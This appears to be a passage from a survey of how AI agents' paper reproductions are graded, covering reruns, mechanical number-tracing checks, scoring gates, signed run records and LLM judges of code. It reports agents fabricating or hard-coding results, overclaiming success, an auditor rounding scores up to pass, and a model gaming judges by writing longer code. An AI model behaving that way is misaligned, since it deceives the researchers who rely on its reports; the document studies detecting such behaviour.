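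The five people who produced the reference values worked on separate servers, using the same version of the code. They could use coding agents but had to inspect the scripts that ran. They had to choose any unspecified random seeds and numbers of repetitions before seeing a score, and could not keep rerunning a valid experiment until it came close to the published number. If the paper reports an average over several seeds, each reference result is also a full average over seeds. Where the paper and code conflicted, they followed the paper's description.

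These rules matter because the formula assumes that D is zero in the reference runs. If all five people had missed the bug that gave every image the same label, their results would have agreed closely on a wrong value, and the grader would have rejected any agent that fixed the bug. To prevent this, the five compared their setups with one another and with the paper. They could still share a misreading of an ambiguous sentence, and all of them could see the published score. Wang and colleagues also required the published score to lie inside the interval before a task entered the benchmark, which removes many such cases, along with results that were wrong in the paper.

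The intervals for some tasks are very wide. In about 30% of the tasks, the gap between the highest and lowest reference results was more than a tenth of the published score. When five runs differ that much, the formula always gives an interval extending more than a tenth of the published score on each side of the mean. An interval that wide is a fair description of a noisy experiment, but a result inside it is weak evidence that the agent did everything right. Faithful runs will also sometimes fail. If an agent carried out all 1,029 experiments correctly, up to about 50 of the results would fall outside their 95% intervals by chance.

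Four models working from the released code succeeded on 68% to 89% of the tasks. Success also required that an integrity audit find no confirmed violation in how the agent obtained the number.

### CORE-Bench's questions

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) had already compared agents' answers with prediction intervals, though for experiments whose results vary much less. Its 90 papers come from computer science, medicine and social science. The code is from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish "capsules" of code, data and the software needed to run them. Siegel and colleagues filtered 5,090 capsules by ten criteria, including that the code run in under 45 minutes and give much the same results each time.

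CORE-Bench has between one and eight questions about each capsule's output, 181 in all. Typical questions are about a network's test accuracy after the tenth round of training, or the correlation between two quantities in a named plot. The agent gets credit for a paper only if it answers every question correctly, and each paper has at least one question whose answer is hard to guess. Each paper is used at three levels of difficulty, with the same questions, which makes 270 tasks. At the easiest level, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers. At the middle level, it receives instructions for building the software environment. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, it receives the code, the data and a README file, and must install the software and work out how to run the code.

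Siegel and colleagues ran each capsule three times and computed a 95% prediction interval for each numerical answer. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. The number is low because of how they selected the capsules; one they rejected gave a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. Alizadeh and colleagues criticize CORE-Bench for its bias toward projects that are already reproducible. This bias makes grading more dependable, but success on the benchmark is weak evidence of how well the method would work on noisier research.

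PaperBench, ReproBridge-Bench and CORE-Bench each use part of the full procedure:

| | PaperBench | ReproBridge-Bench | CORE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the code | The agent, then the grader on a fresh machine | The agent, in a fresh session | The agent, on a fresh machine |
| What the result is compared with | The paper's findings | Five human-verified runs | Three manual runs |
| How the grader decides | LLM judge with rubric | Interval and integrity audit | Interval or fixed answer |

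PaperBench reruns the work on a fresh machine but relies on a judge to interpret the results. ReproBridge-Bench and PRBench compare numbers by formula, but take them from the agent's own run. The strongest version of the method would combine PaperBench's fresh machine, ReproBridge-Bench's reference values and a fixed output format like PRBench's.

### What went wrong in practice

The best agent solved 21% of the tasks in CORE-Bench Hard in 2024. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report that one agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version. They also sorted 56 failures by cause, and the largest group was 18 wrong metrics or wrong computations. In one case the agent skipped preprocessing the data and so reported a wrong value. The number was of the right kind, and only comparing it with a reference value exposed the mistake.

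The corrections were necessary because the original grading rejected good answers. When three runs give identical numbers, their standard deviation is zero and the prediction interval has no width. A correct answer then counts as wrong if it differs in the tenth decimal place because another processor rounds differently. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that this problem and some ambiguous questions led to eight false rejections for one agent. Regrading those tasks and removing one that had become impossible to complete raised the agent's score from 78% to 95%.

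Nadgir and colleagues widened the intervals by the default tolerance of a standard Python comparison function, about one part in 100,000, and accepted unrounded answers where the reference value was rounded. ReproBridge-Bench's 1% minimum solves the same problem but is about a thousand times looser. The smaller tolerance is better for a calculation that should give the same answer every time, since a 1% discrepancy would probably mean something had gone wrong.

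Nadgir and colleagues also found that in 20 of the original 45 tasks, an agent could get the answer from files that existed before it ran anything. PaperBench's timestamp rule is meant to exclude such files, but CORE-Bench's grader receives only the answers, so it can't apply that rule.

Three reference runs were sometimes too few. One question asked which line in a plot was highest at a certain point, and all three runs gave the same answer. After several agents gave a different answer without any visible mistake, the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. Such variation is easy to miss. If a script gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, three runs will all agree about half the time, and five runs about a third of the time.

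The software on the clean machine can also affect the result. For another task, Python 3.12 with recent libraries gave a different answer from the original, which was obtained with Python 3.6. A grader who reran that task with current software would reject a faithful reproduction, so the submission needs to specify the version of every package it uses, and the grader needs to install those versions.

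## The case for combining reruns, mechanical checks and judges

Rerunning a script can show that it produces 91.2%, but not that it trained on the right photographs. A judge can check the choice of photographs, but may not notice that the script crashes. Several groups therefore combine the two methods and add mechanical checks, which are programs that apply a fixed rule to the submitted files, such as requiring every number in the write-up to appear in a log. These checks usually take less than a second because they don't use a language model or run the agent's code.

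Starting with the mechanical checks costs the least, because they can stop a bad submission before anyone pays for a fresh machine. A rerun then shows whether the code regenerates the numbers. The judge assesses the remaining questions, such as whether the experiment is the one in the paper. For the leaf classifier, a mechanical check could find that the training script imports a file that doesn't exist, and that no log contains the 91.2% in the results table.

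### Gates and weighted criteria

A grader who uses several methods needs a rule for combining their results. Under the PaperBench formula, a submission that fails a criterion loses only that criterion's share of the points. A gate is a condition whose failure voids either the whole score or the items that depend on it. PaperBench already has one gate outside its formula, because a submission without reproduce.sh gets no points for execution or results, however good its code is.

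*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of 100 programming tasks, uses three kinds of grading rule. Weighted criteria give partial credit. Blockers are essential criteria that cap the score, for example at 60%, if the work fails them. Gates carry no weight, but failing one sets the score to zero. One gate requires the agent to leave the project's own tests untouched.

Suppose the leaf classifier's script now runs, but skips the training and prints 91.2%. It also splits the data wrongly. A judge using the eight-leaf rubric fails the leaves for the data split and for completed training, but it sees an accuracy in the log and passes the other six. The score then depends on what the failed training leaf does:

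| Rule for the failed training leaf | Score |
|---|---|
| Weighted criterion only | 77% |
| Blocker that caps the score at 60% | 60% |
| Gate that voids the leaves for completed evaluation and accuracy | 47% |
| Gate that voids the whole score | 0% |

The cap lowers the total but doesn't remove the credit for the invented accuracy. If bad code had already brought the total below 60%, the cap would have changed nothing. The gate on dependent leaves removes the credit that rests on the missing training run and keeps the credit for the code. It requires someone to record which leaves depend on which, and PaperBench's trees don't contain that information.

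*KWBench* (2026), which tests models on professional work, argues for voiding the whole score. If an answer fails any mandatory criterion, it gets zero. Otherwise

score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g and i are the shares of "good-to-have" and "ideal" criteria that the answer meets. A financial model with the wrong discount rate is harmful however well it reads, and partial credit for it "rewards fluency". This reasoning fits the decision about whether a reproduction claim holds better than it fits the measurement of progress.

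*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) defines a measure, "failure score retention", that can show whether a rubric needs a gate. It is the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. In the leaf classifier's rubric, a submission that fails only the leaf for completed training keeps 90%, which is far too much for an experiment that never took place. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses gates for the same reason. In one of its manufacturing tasks, a cutting program that would make the tool collide with the part gets zero, no matter how close the simulated shape is to the target.

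### Checking the numbers before a model reads them

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, put mechanical checks in front of an LLM auditor. Their system takes a folder containing an agent's scripts, logs and report. It first indexes every decimal number in the logs, so that it can match a logged 0.65 with a reported 65%. It then applies four rules to the report:

- A number must have the same sign as in the log.
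- A number in a row that cites a particular log must appear in that log.
- A mean and its standard deviation, or the two ends of an interval, must appear together on one line of a log.
- A number with three or more decimal places must appear in some log.

The last rule would skip an accuracy written as 91.2% but not one written as 0.912. Tracing numbers to logs is a promising place to start because FabScore, an earlier audit, found that 85.9% of fabricated results contradict the agent's logs.

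A second program parses the scripts without running them and checks for six suspicious patterns. These include a performance figure typed into a print statement, a list of constants stored as results, random data that a script substitutes when the real data are missing, and the use of test scores to choose the best model. The auditor runs last. It can read the files but not change them, and it gets a list of defects to look for instead of the agent's own summary. A submission must pass both the mechanical layer and the auditor.

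Yang and colleagues tested this on sixteen folders, nine clean and seven defective. Two of the defects arose naturally, and the researchers planted the other five in copies of clean folders. Each auditor read every folder three times, and the table gives the majority verdict.

| Checker | Defective folders blocked (of 7) | Clean folders blocked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical layer | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 0 |
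| Codex | 7 | 0 |
| Mechanical layer and Claude Sonnet | 6 | 2 |
| Mechanical layer and Codex | 7 | 2 |

The mechanical layer blocked one of the five for the wrong reason. The report gave a sales total of 720.591 when the monthly figures add up to 720.587, but the layer flagged 28 other figures that the agent had converted to millions, and it still flagged them after the researchers corrected the total. The layer missed a conclusion that went beyond its evidence. It also missed a script that finished normally but divided by the wrong sample size, which made every reported error figure wrong.

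Both clean folders it blocked contained correct numbers. In one, the agent had calculated an interval from 25 logged errors in 10,000 tests and explained how. In the other, the report described a result as "1.4598 percentage points below" a baseline, while the log had −1.4598.

On accuracy alone, this test is evidence against combining the methods. Codex graded all sixteen folders correctly on its own, and adding the mechanical layer only introduced two false rejects. The layer didn't make up for the weaker auditor, Claude Sonnet, either. Claude Sonnet missed the wrong sample size every time, and the mechanical layer missed it too. The advantage here was lower cost, since the mechanical layer could have settled seven of the sixteen folders without the auditor, though it would have got two of those wrong.

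The test had only sixteen folders, and Codex's perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%. The researchers also finished the mechanical rules while looking at these folders, and afterwards they changed the label of the folder with the calculated interval from defective to clean. Under the original label, Codex missed one of eight defects. The researchers then froze the rules and ran them on 18 new reports. The code scan raised no serious alarm, and the number tracer wrongly flagged 2 of 289 numbers. None of the new reports had a defect, so the detection rate on unseen work is still unknown.

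The two wrongly flagged numbers were in different reports, so a rule that blocked any report with a flagged number would have blocked 2 of 18 honest reports, or 11%. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend blocking a submission only for faults found by the code scan, and passing flagged numbers to the auditor as evidence. That seems right, because an auditor can easily see that an interval follows from logged counts.

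The number tracer was useful on work from outside the project. Yang and colleagues ran it on seven papers that another AI research system, AI-Researcher, had published as showcases, together with their logs. In three papers, it found 25 experimental figures that had no supporting log or were higher than any value in the logs. One paper reports values up to 0.1226 for a measure of recommendation quality, but the highest value in its twelve logs is 0.0693.

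VeriLoop does not rerun anything. A script that writes invented numbers to a log can pass both the tracer and a rerun. The code scan might catch such a script if the numbers are typed in as constants.

### Findings and verdicts

A judge that finds a fault may still give a high score. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, observed this in a review system for what they call Agent-Native Research Artifacts. These are packages that replace a paper with linked files of claims, code, raw results and a history of failed attempts. The review has three levels:

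1. A program checks in seconds that the required files exist and that the links between them work.
2. An LLM auditor takes minutes to read the package and scores six aspects of its argument from 1 to 5, such as whether the cited experiments support each claim.
3. A coding agent spends hours or days running small versions of the main experiments. It doesn't see the reported numbers, and it checks only the direction of a result, such as whether method A beats method B.

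The third level is weaker than a full rerun because a small experiment can confirm that A beats B without showing that the published margin is right. Claims that need more compute to test than the budget allows stay marked as unverified.

To test the auditor, Liu and colleagues planted five faults in each of 23 packages, and it found 95 of the 115. It caught every claim that cited a nonexistent experiment, every claim that should have been limited to a narrower setting, and every claim for an approach that the package's history recorded as a failure. But it found only 5 of the 23 experiments that pointed to a nonexistent claim, because it worked through the package claim by claim and rarely came across an experiment that no claim used. A program can find all of these by comparing two lists, and Liu and colleagues propose moving that check to the first level. This is better evidence for combining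 the methods than VeriLoop's test, because the program would catch something that the judge usually misses.

The auditor's scores were less reliable than its findings. In 17 of the 23 packages, it rounded its overall average up just enough to pass the acceptance threshold, although every package contained planted faults. In 22 packages, it correctly flagged the claim for a failed approach as critical, but scored that aspect 3 or 4 instead of the 1 or 2 the rubric prescribes. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model should report findings and a fixed rule should compute the verdict from them.

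They didn't test that remedy. A rule that fails any package with a critical finding would stop the rounding, but it would depend heavily on which faults the auditor labels "critical", and a lenient auditor could start calling the same faults "major". The rule also can't act on a fault that the auditor doesn't report.

*RECLAIM* (2026), which grades agents' reproductions of machine-learning papers, partly combines these methods. Its auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, traces each reported number to the execution that produced it. A serious flag, such as one for a number copied from the paper or hard-coded, forces the score to zero. In other cases, the auditor still chooses a score from 0 to 10, and a fixed rule converts it into a verdict.

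Liu and colleagues also had agents reproduce parts of 15 PaperBench papers. One agent per paper worked from the new kind of package, and another from the ordinary paper and its code. In three of the 30 runs, the agent fabricated results, even though the instructions hid the expected numbers. One of these agents reported identical accuracies for every configuration. The judge, which didn't know which materials an agent had used, caught all three fabrications, but it could have missed others.

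The three runs nevertheless scored 40.8%, 55.0% and 38.2%. On the same papers, the agents with the other set of materials scored 49.8%, 76.2% and 48.9%, and the judge found no fabrication in their work. So each fabricated run earned between 72% and 82% of the other run's score. Some of those points were probably deserved, since every run included easy tasks such as setting up a model. But the average for agents with the paper and code was 57.4%, so a reader who saw only the 55.0% would have taken it for an ordinary attempt.

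### Voiding what rests on bad evidence

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds gates to an LLM judge's scores. Agents carry out a whole research project, from the literature review to the final write-up, based on a published paper they aren't allowed to consult. The first project, decoding movement from brain recordings, has ten required claims, four about the method and six about experimental results. The researchers set a success criterion for each claim before any agent started.

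The judge rates 99 items from 0 to 4. Eight gates can set items to zero, and one of them covers fabricated execution, meaning an experiment that never ran or a published number passed off as the agent's own. The judge may apply a gate only on evidence that someone else could verify. Otherwise, it records the suspicion but doesn't change the score. A gate normally sets to zero only the items that depend on the bad evidence. For the most serious violations, including fabricated execution, the entire score becomes zero if nobody can tell which items are affected.

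These rules distinguish dishonesty from failure. An agent that runs a complete experiment and gets a negative result can still earn 3 out of 4 for carrying the claim through, even when the target is unreachable. An agent that invents a success risks losing that credit. However, the scored runs triggered only one gate, for a figure the agent had plotted from the wrong result file, so the gate for fabricated execution has not been tested on a real case.

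The runs revealed a gap between what agents reported and what they had achieved. In the first round, four of the nine systems each reported success on eight of the ten claims. The judge, Claude Opus 5, found that two of those four had met one criterion each, and the other two had met three and four. No system met more than four. On a second project with eleven claims, one of eight systems met all of them, and the eight together met 25 of 88.

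The strongest reason to keep a judge after the other checks is that someone has to compare the experiment with the criterion. The unmet claims of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, illustrate this. One criterion required the decoder to still work when only 20% of the recorded neurons remain, but the agent tested it only at 70%. Another required the decoder to beat specified older methods, but the agent chose its own methods for comparison. The agent may well have run those experiments as reported. Even if their numbers matched the logs and came out the same in a rerun, the claims would still be unproven.

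The verdict depends on which model is the judge, though. GPT-6 Astra, as a second judge, found 5 of the 90 claims met in the same first-round work where Claude Opus 5 found 14. Their overall scores for one run were 92.3 and 63.5. The two judges still ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

### Records made during the run

Checks on logs are reliable only if the logs are accurate, and the agent or its software usually writes them. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that made it. Some records are wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used framework, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs with models from one group of vendors. When a model requested several actions at once, the software rejected the request and recorded neither the request nor the rejection.

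Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, proposed that authors submit records they cannot alter afterwards. Their program, K-Veritas, wraps the command that starts an experiment. It captures everything the script prints, samples processor and memory use every second, and computes hashes of the source files before and after the run. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone changes the file. The program then combines all of this into a record R and sends only the hash of R to an independent service, which returns a signature:

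signature = Sign(Hash(R))

The author never holds the signing key. Changing one digit in the record changes its hash, so the signature no longer matches, and anyone can check this with the public key. The service also counts every run under the program, including failures, which makes it harder to run an experiment twenty times and report only the best result.

K-Veritas records an agent's actions as a chain of entries. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so deleting or reordering an action breaks every later link. The program writes each entry before the action takes effect, so an agent can't act first and leave the action out of the record.

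Such a record would show whether the leaf classifier's training script ever ran on the agent's machine and printed 91.2%. The submission would still fail on a clean machine, but the grader would know whether to ask for the missing file or suspect a fabricated result.

The record can't show that the run was the right experiment. Training on the wrong photographs leaves as good a record as training on the right ones, and Keita and Homan acknowledge that signing the record doesn't fix a badly designed experiment. A modified operating system can also feed the program false measurements. Faking the computing load as well is easier than Keita and Homan argue. They say it requires most of the work of real research, but a script could train any network for two hours and then print 91.2%. The record preserves a hash of that script, so a grader who has the script can confirm that it is the one that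 ran and search it for the constant.

### Honest work and upkeep

Each extra gate can reject more sound work. Suppose a submission must pass three gates, each of which rejects 5% of sound submissions and accepts 30% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the bad submissions get through, but 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of the sound ones fail. If the gates tend to miss the same faults, as the mechanical layer and Claude Sonnet did, more than 2.7% of the bad submissions get through.

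An error at a gate can also wipe out the whole score, whereas an error on one leaf criterion might take off 10%. So a gate should have a very low false-reject rate, and an agent whose work it blocks should get the reason and a chance to respond. VeriLoop reports the file and line that caused each block, which at least makes an appeal practical.

The parts also need maintenance. Yang and colleagues have already revised their number tracer to avoid some of the false alarms, but the new version needs a fresh test to show whether it works better. K-Veritas needs a signing service that neither the authors nor their employers control, and someone to protect its keys. None of these projects has tested the full sequence of mechanical checks, a complete rerun on a clean machine and a judge on the same set of reproduction claims, so nobody has measured how much the combination improves on its best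 single part.

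## Can a judge tell working code from broken code by reading it?

Code-only grading makes sense only if a judge can recognize working code without seeing it run. Judges do this well enough to rank agents over many tasks, and most current models seldom miss a bug in a short piece of code. Their verdicts on single submissions are much less reliable. Some judges approve code that cannot start, and others reject a large share of working code.

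### Accuracy by kind of leaf

The PaperBench judge is least accurate on code. Starace and colleagues broke down the JudgeEval results, in which people's verdicts count as the truth, by kind of leaf. The table gives the F1 for several judge models:

| Judge model | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
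| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The judge can check a result match leaf against the rerun's output, but for a code development leaf it has only the submitted files and the paper. On code development leaves, o3-mini gets about halfway from guessing to perfect agreement with expert graders, compared with nearly nine tenths of the way on result match leaves. Starace and colleagues consider its code development score of 0.72 acceptable for tracking progress, but the score measures agreement with experts, who can miss bugs too. A direct test would check how much of the code the judge passes actually works, which JudgeEval doesn't do.

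Scores also fall steeply from code to results:

| Who did the work | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, made to use its full time | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Human scores show a similar drop from code to execution, so the drop may not mean that the judge credits a lot of code that doesn't work. Running an experiment is harder than writing the code for it. The agent has to obtain the data, fit the training into the time available and call every step from reproduce.sh, and even code without bugs can miss the paper's finding. The execution score was 10% of the code score for o1 and 28% for the people, which may mean that more of o1's code was broken, but the human figures cover only three papers.

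Code-Dev, the variant of PaperBench that grades only code, needs no graphics processor and cuts the cost of grading from about $66 to $10 per paper. For o1, scores on Code-Dev and the full benchmark had a correlation of 0.48, so one accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the other. This correlation is a rough guide to how well reading code predicts whether it works. It is raised by the rubric items for code, which count toward both scores, and lowered by differences between attempts at the same paper, such as o1's three full scores of 21%, 0% and 29% on one paper. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication.

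### Approval of code that cannot run

Some of the clearest evidence against judging code by reading it came from an accident. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of three small models on 421 short Python problems. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions of it trained further with reinforcement learning, one rewarded when its code passed tests and the other when a language-model judge approved it. The first run had 32 answers per problem, and the repeat had 128, generated from the released copies of the models on different hardware.

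In the second run, both trained models wrote mostly invalid Python. Python's parser rejects such code, so it cannot run at all. Nearly all the errors were surplus or mismatched closing brackets, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. The judge, the larger Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, hardly changed its scores. The table compares the base model with the model trained on a judge's approval:

| | Base model | Judge-trained model |
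|---|---|---|
| Invalid answers, first run | 0.39% | 0.42% |
| Invalid answers, second run | 0.40% | 66.90% |
| Judge's Pass@32, first run | 95.96% | 96.67% |
| Judge's Pass@32, second run | 96.10% | 93.95% |

The model trained on tests followed the same pattern. Its invalid answers rose from 0.42% to 63.04%, and its Pass@32 fell from 95.72% to 92.70%.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. If a model has written n answers to a problem and c of them succeed, then

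Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers fail. Success here means that the judge approved the answer. Pass@k rises quickly with k. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of approval, 32 attempts will include at least one approved answer about 97% of the time (1 − 0.9³²).

The scoring method therefore explains some of the stability, since a third of the answers still parsed and a problem needs only one approval. But when Fetanat counted an approval only if the code also parsed, the judge-trained model's Pass@32 in the second run fell from 93.95% to 58.74%. The difference consists of problems where the judge approved only code that could not run.

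The judge approved 60.56% of this model's invalid answers and 83.35% of those that parsed. Out of 1,000 answers, 669 are invalid and 331 parse, so the judge approves

- 669 × 0.6056 = 405 invalid answers
- 331 × 0.8335 = 276 answers that parse

Of the 681 approvals, 405 (59.5%) are for invalid code. The same judge also approved 47.69% of the base model's invalid answers, but that model gave so few invalid answers that they made up only 0.23% of its approved answers. A developer who tests a judge on code that mostly works could easily miss how often it approves invalid code.

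To test milder damage, Fetanat added one extra bracket to varying shares of the base model's answers. The judge's approval of the damaged answers fell from 84.1% to 60.2%, so the judge noticed some of the damage. When nearly every answer had an extra bracket, Pass@32 was still 91.9% according to the judge but 0% according to the tests.

The judge's instructions may have made matters worse, because they included a reference solution and required a single-character reply with no reasoning. Under those conditions, a judge can easily compare the general approach of the two programs and treat a stray bracket as a typing error. A smaller judge, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, had the same instructions but approved only 30.4% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers, and its Pass@32 fell by about 16 points between the runs. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes an earlier comparison with the opposite result,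 in which smaller or open models often passed incorrect code and large proprietary ones were the most reliable.

This is one incident, and its cause is unknown because nobody kept records of the original model files. The problems were short, and both judges were open models from 2024. The judge also scored the two runs separately, so a change in its behavior could account for some of the small drop. A grader who receives one submission is in the position of Pass@1, not Pass@32. With one attempt, the judge scored the judge-trained model 16 points below the base model, so it did detect that something was wrong, but with 128 attempts the gap was 0.7 points. The result is most worrying for anyone who generates many submissions and keeps one that a judge rates well.

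Fetanat recommends reporting every judge score alongside the share of answers that parse. Python's parser can check this without running the code, and none of the 70,239 invalid answers in the second run passed the tests. But code that parses can still be wrong. With 128 attempts, the judge-trained model scored 66.51% under the judge and syntax check combined and 28.27% under the tests, although the tests also failed some sound answers for using an unexpected function name. A syntax check would also miss the leaf classifier's missing module, because every file in its repository can be valid Python.

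### The right steps and the wrong output

Code can also follow the paper's method step by step and still fail. *SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely code followed the method and whether that same code worked. Its 100 tasks come from 36 papers on language processing. In each task, a model writes one function in an existing repository from the paper's description of an algorithm, and the function must give the right output on ten test cases.

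The score based on reading requires the model to label each step of its code with a comment. GPT-4o matches these comments to the steps of a reference solution, and a program checks whether data flows between the steps as it does in the reference. Matching steps and data flows earn points according to their complexity, up to a total of 1.

Without any tools, the models averaged 0.731 on this score, while most of them got fewer than 10% of the functions right. When Xiang and colleagues let the models search the paper and the repository and try out their code, the reading score rose by 0.060 on average, and the share of correct functions rose by 18 points to 23.5%. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 39% right. The reading score also poorly predicted which model wrote better code. GPT-4o and o3-mini (at its highest reasoning effort) scored almost the same, 0.808 and 0.810, but GPT-4o got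 27% of the functions right and o3-mini got 16%.

These gaps show that credit for "implements the method" may be weak evidence that the code works. They don't show that GPT-4o failed as a judge, because Xiang and colleagues designed the reading score to measure whether a model understands an algorithm. Some functions failed because the paper left out a detail. When the researchers supplied the missing details, DeepSeek-V3 went from 22% correct to 47%. A judge that had only the paper could reasonably have accepted some of those functions.

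### Reading changes to existing software

The best evidence for judging code by reading it comes from software repairs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems reported in real Python projects, with tests that show whether a patch (a set of changes to the code) fixes the problem. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, an agent explores each project and writes a rubric, and then GPT-5.4 scores patches against it without running anything. The judge sees only the problem description, the changed lines and the rubric.

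The researchers compared these scores with the test results for 7,291 patches from fifteen systems. In a random pair of one working and one failing patch for the same problem, the working patch scored higher 82.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores put every working patch above every failing one on 27% of the problems and did no better than chance on 9%.

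The scores were even better at ranking the systems. The researchers averaged each system's scores on only its failing patches, and the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the ranking by number of problems solved. Better systems write better patches even when those patches fail, and the judge can see this from the code.

Accepting or rejecting single patches is harder. Working patches scored 0.836 on average. A grader who used that score as the pass mark would accept 17.9% of the failing patches and could still reject up to half of the working ones. One patch to an astronomy package scored 0.943 even though it contained a malformed line that stopped the package from loading.

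Some of these disagreements come from the tests rather than the judge. In one problem, a web framework crashed when a user entered a year that was out of range. The judge gave full marks to nine patches that fixed the crash sensibly, but all fifteen submissions failed because the test required a specific return value that the problem description never mentioned. In another problem, though, the judge gave three patches 0.76 and a fourth 0.24, even though all four made the same change.

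Reading can even beat running the code if the tests are poor. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had two models write sixteen patches for each of the same 500 problems and compared ways to choose the best one. The table shows the share of problems that the chosen patch solved:

| How the patch was chosen | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder |
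|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By running tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By a judge with a rubric that an agent wrote | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By running the real tests (the upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the tests and the rubrics. A generated test has to run in the project's environment and separate good patches from bad ones, and Raghavendra and colleagues consider writing such tests more brittle than writing rubric criteria. The judge still fell well short of the real tests. For reproduction claims, a rerun is only as useful as the comparison that follows it. If the grader compares the rerun's output with a bad reference value, a careful reader may do better.

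Repairs are relatively easy to judge by reading. The official fixes in SWE-bench Verified change a median of seven lines, in projects that already work. The agents could also run commands while they wrote their patches, so code that fails to parse was probably rare. Reproduction from released code can be similar if the agent only has to repair a few lines. An agent working from the paper alone has to write a whole repository, with no working version to start from, and the judge has to consider how all of its parts fit together.

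### Good rankings from poor single verdicts

A judge can rank models well even if it often disagrees with people about individual pieces of work. In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), two judge models used screenshots, source code and about 26 criteria per task to score web pages that eight models had built for 671 tasks. The judges' rankings of the eight models had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.905 with the human ranking. But the judges agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 comparisons between two pages. Ties presumably counted as a third outcome, since random guessing between two outcomes would agree with people about half the time. The judge with the better overall ranking agreed with people less often on single comparisons.

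Both results can be true because errors that favor different models on different pages largely cancel out when averaged over hundreds of tasks. A grader judging a single reproduction claim can't average out its errors this way. The rank correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only eight models.

Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, and training can create one. The Qwen team trained a model using judges that looked at static screenshots, or at screenshots and code, and the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. With a third judge, which used recordings of a program clicking, scrolling and typing on the live page, code length stayed stable and the model did better on test tasks. The third judge is still a language model, but it has evidence from running the code, as the PaperBench judge does when it grades results.

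### How the newest judges err

The Qwen judge in the replay study approved too much broken code, but newer models more often reject working code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes RTLReview-Bench, a test in which twelve current models reviewed pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a chip design language. Simulations had confirmed which modules worked. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

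The false rejects can do a lot of damage. Suppose again that 40 of 100 claims hold. A judge that accepts 3.5% of bad claims and refuses 59% of good ones would credit about 2 of the 60 bad claims and refuse about 24 of the 40 good ones. Most good work would fail, even though almost everything the judge approved would be sound. A judge at the other end of the range would refuse only one good claim. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and a grader can only learn how often a model makes each kind of error by testing it on both code known to work and code known to be broken.

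The judge's instructions also matter. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on three sets of short programs, including the two sets in the replay study. Without running tests, the models often rejected correct code, and they did so more often when given more elaborate instructions. When GPT-4o had to explain its verdict, it accepted none of the faulty programs from those two sets. The Qwen judge, which had to give a one-character verdict with no explanation, approved most of the invalid code it was given. The models and the kinds of fault also differed, so the explanations may not be the main reason for the difference, but a one-character verdict is a poor way to grade code.

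A judge does better when it can explore the repository and has a correct version or tests to check the code against. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 predicted whether patches were correct with 93.0% accuracy without running them. It could search the whole repository and read both a correct patch and the tests. Models that answered in a single call, without exploring the code, reached 80% to 87%. Graders of reproductions rarely have such tests, but if the original code has been released, they can use it as the correct version.

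Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on longer work. Part of their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 843 yes-or-no criteria about the full records of coding agents' sessions. The records average about 49,000 tokens (a token is roughly a short word). The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, close to the 90.5% that people reached before the researchers settled disagreements among them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 85.0%.

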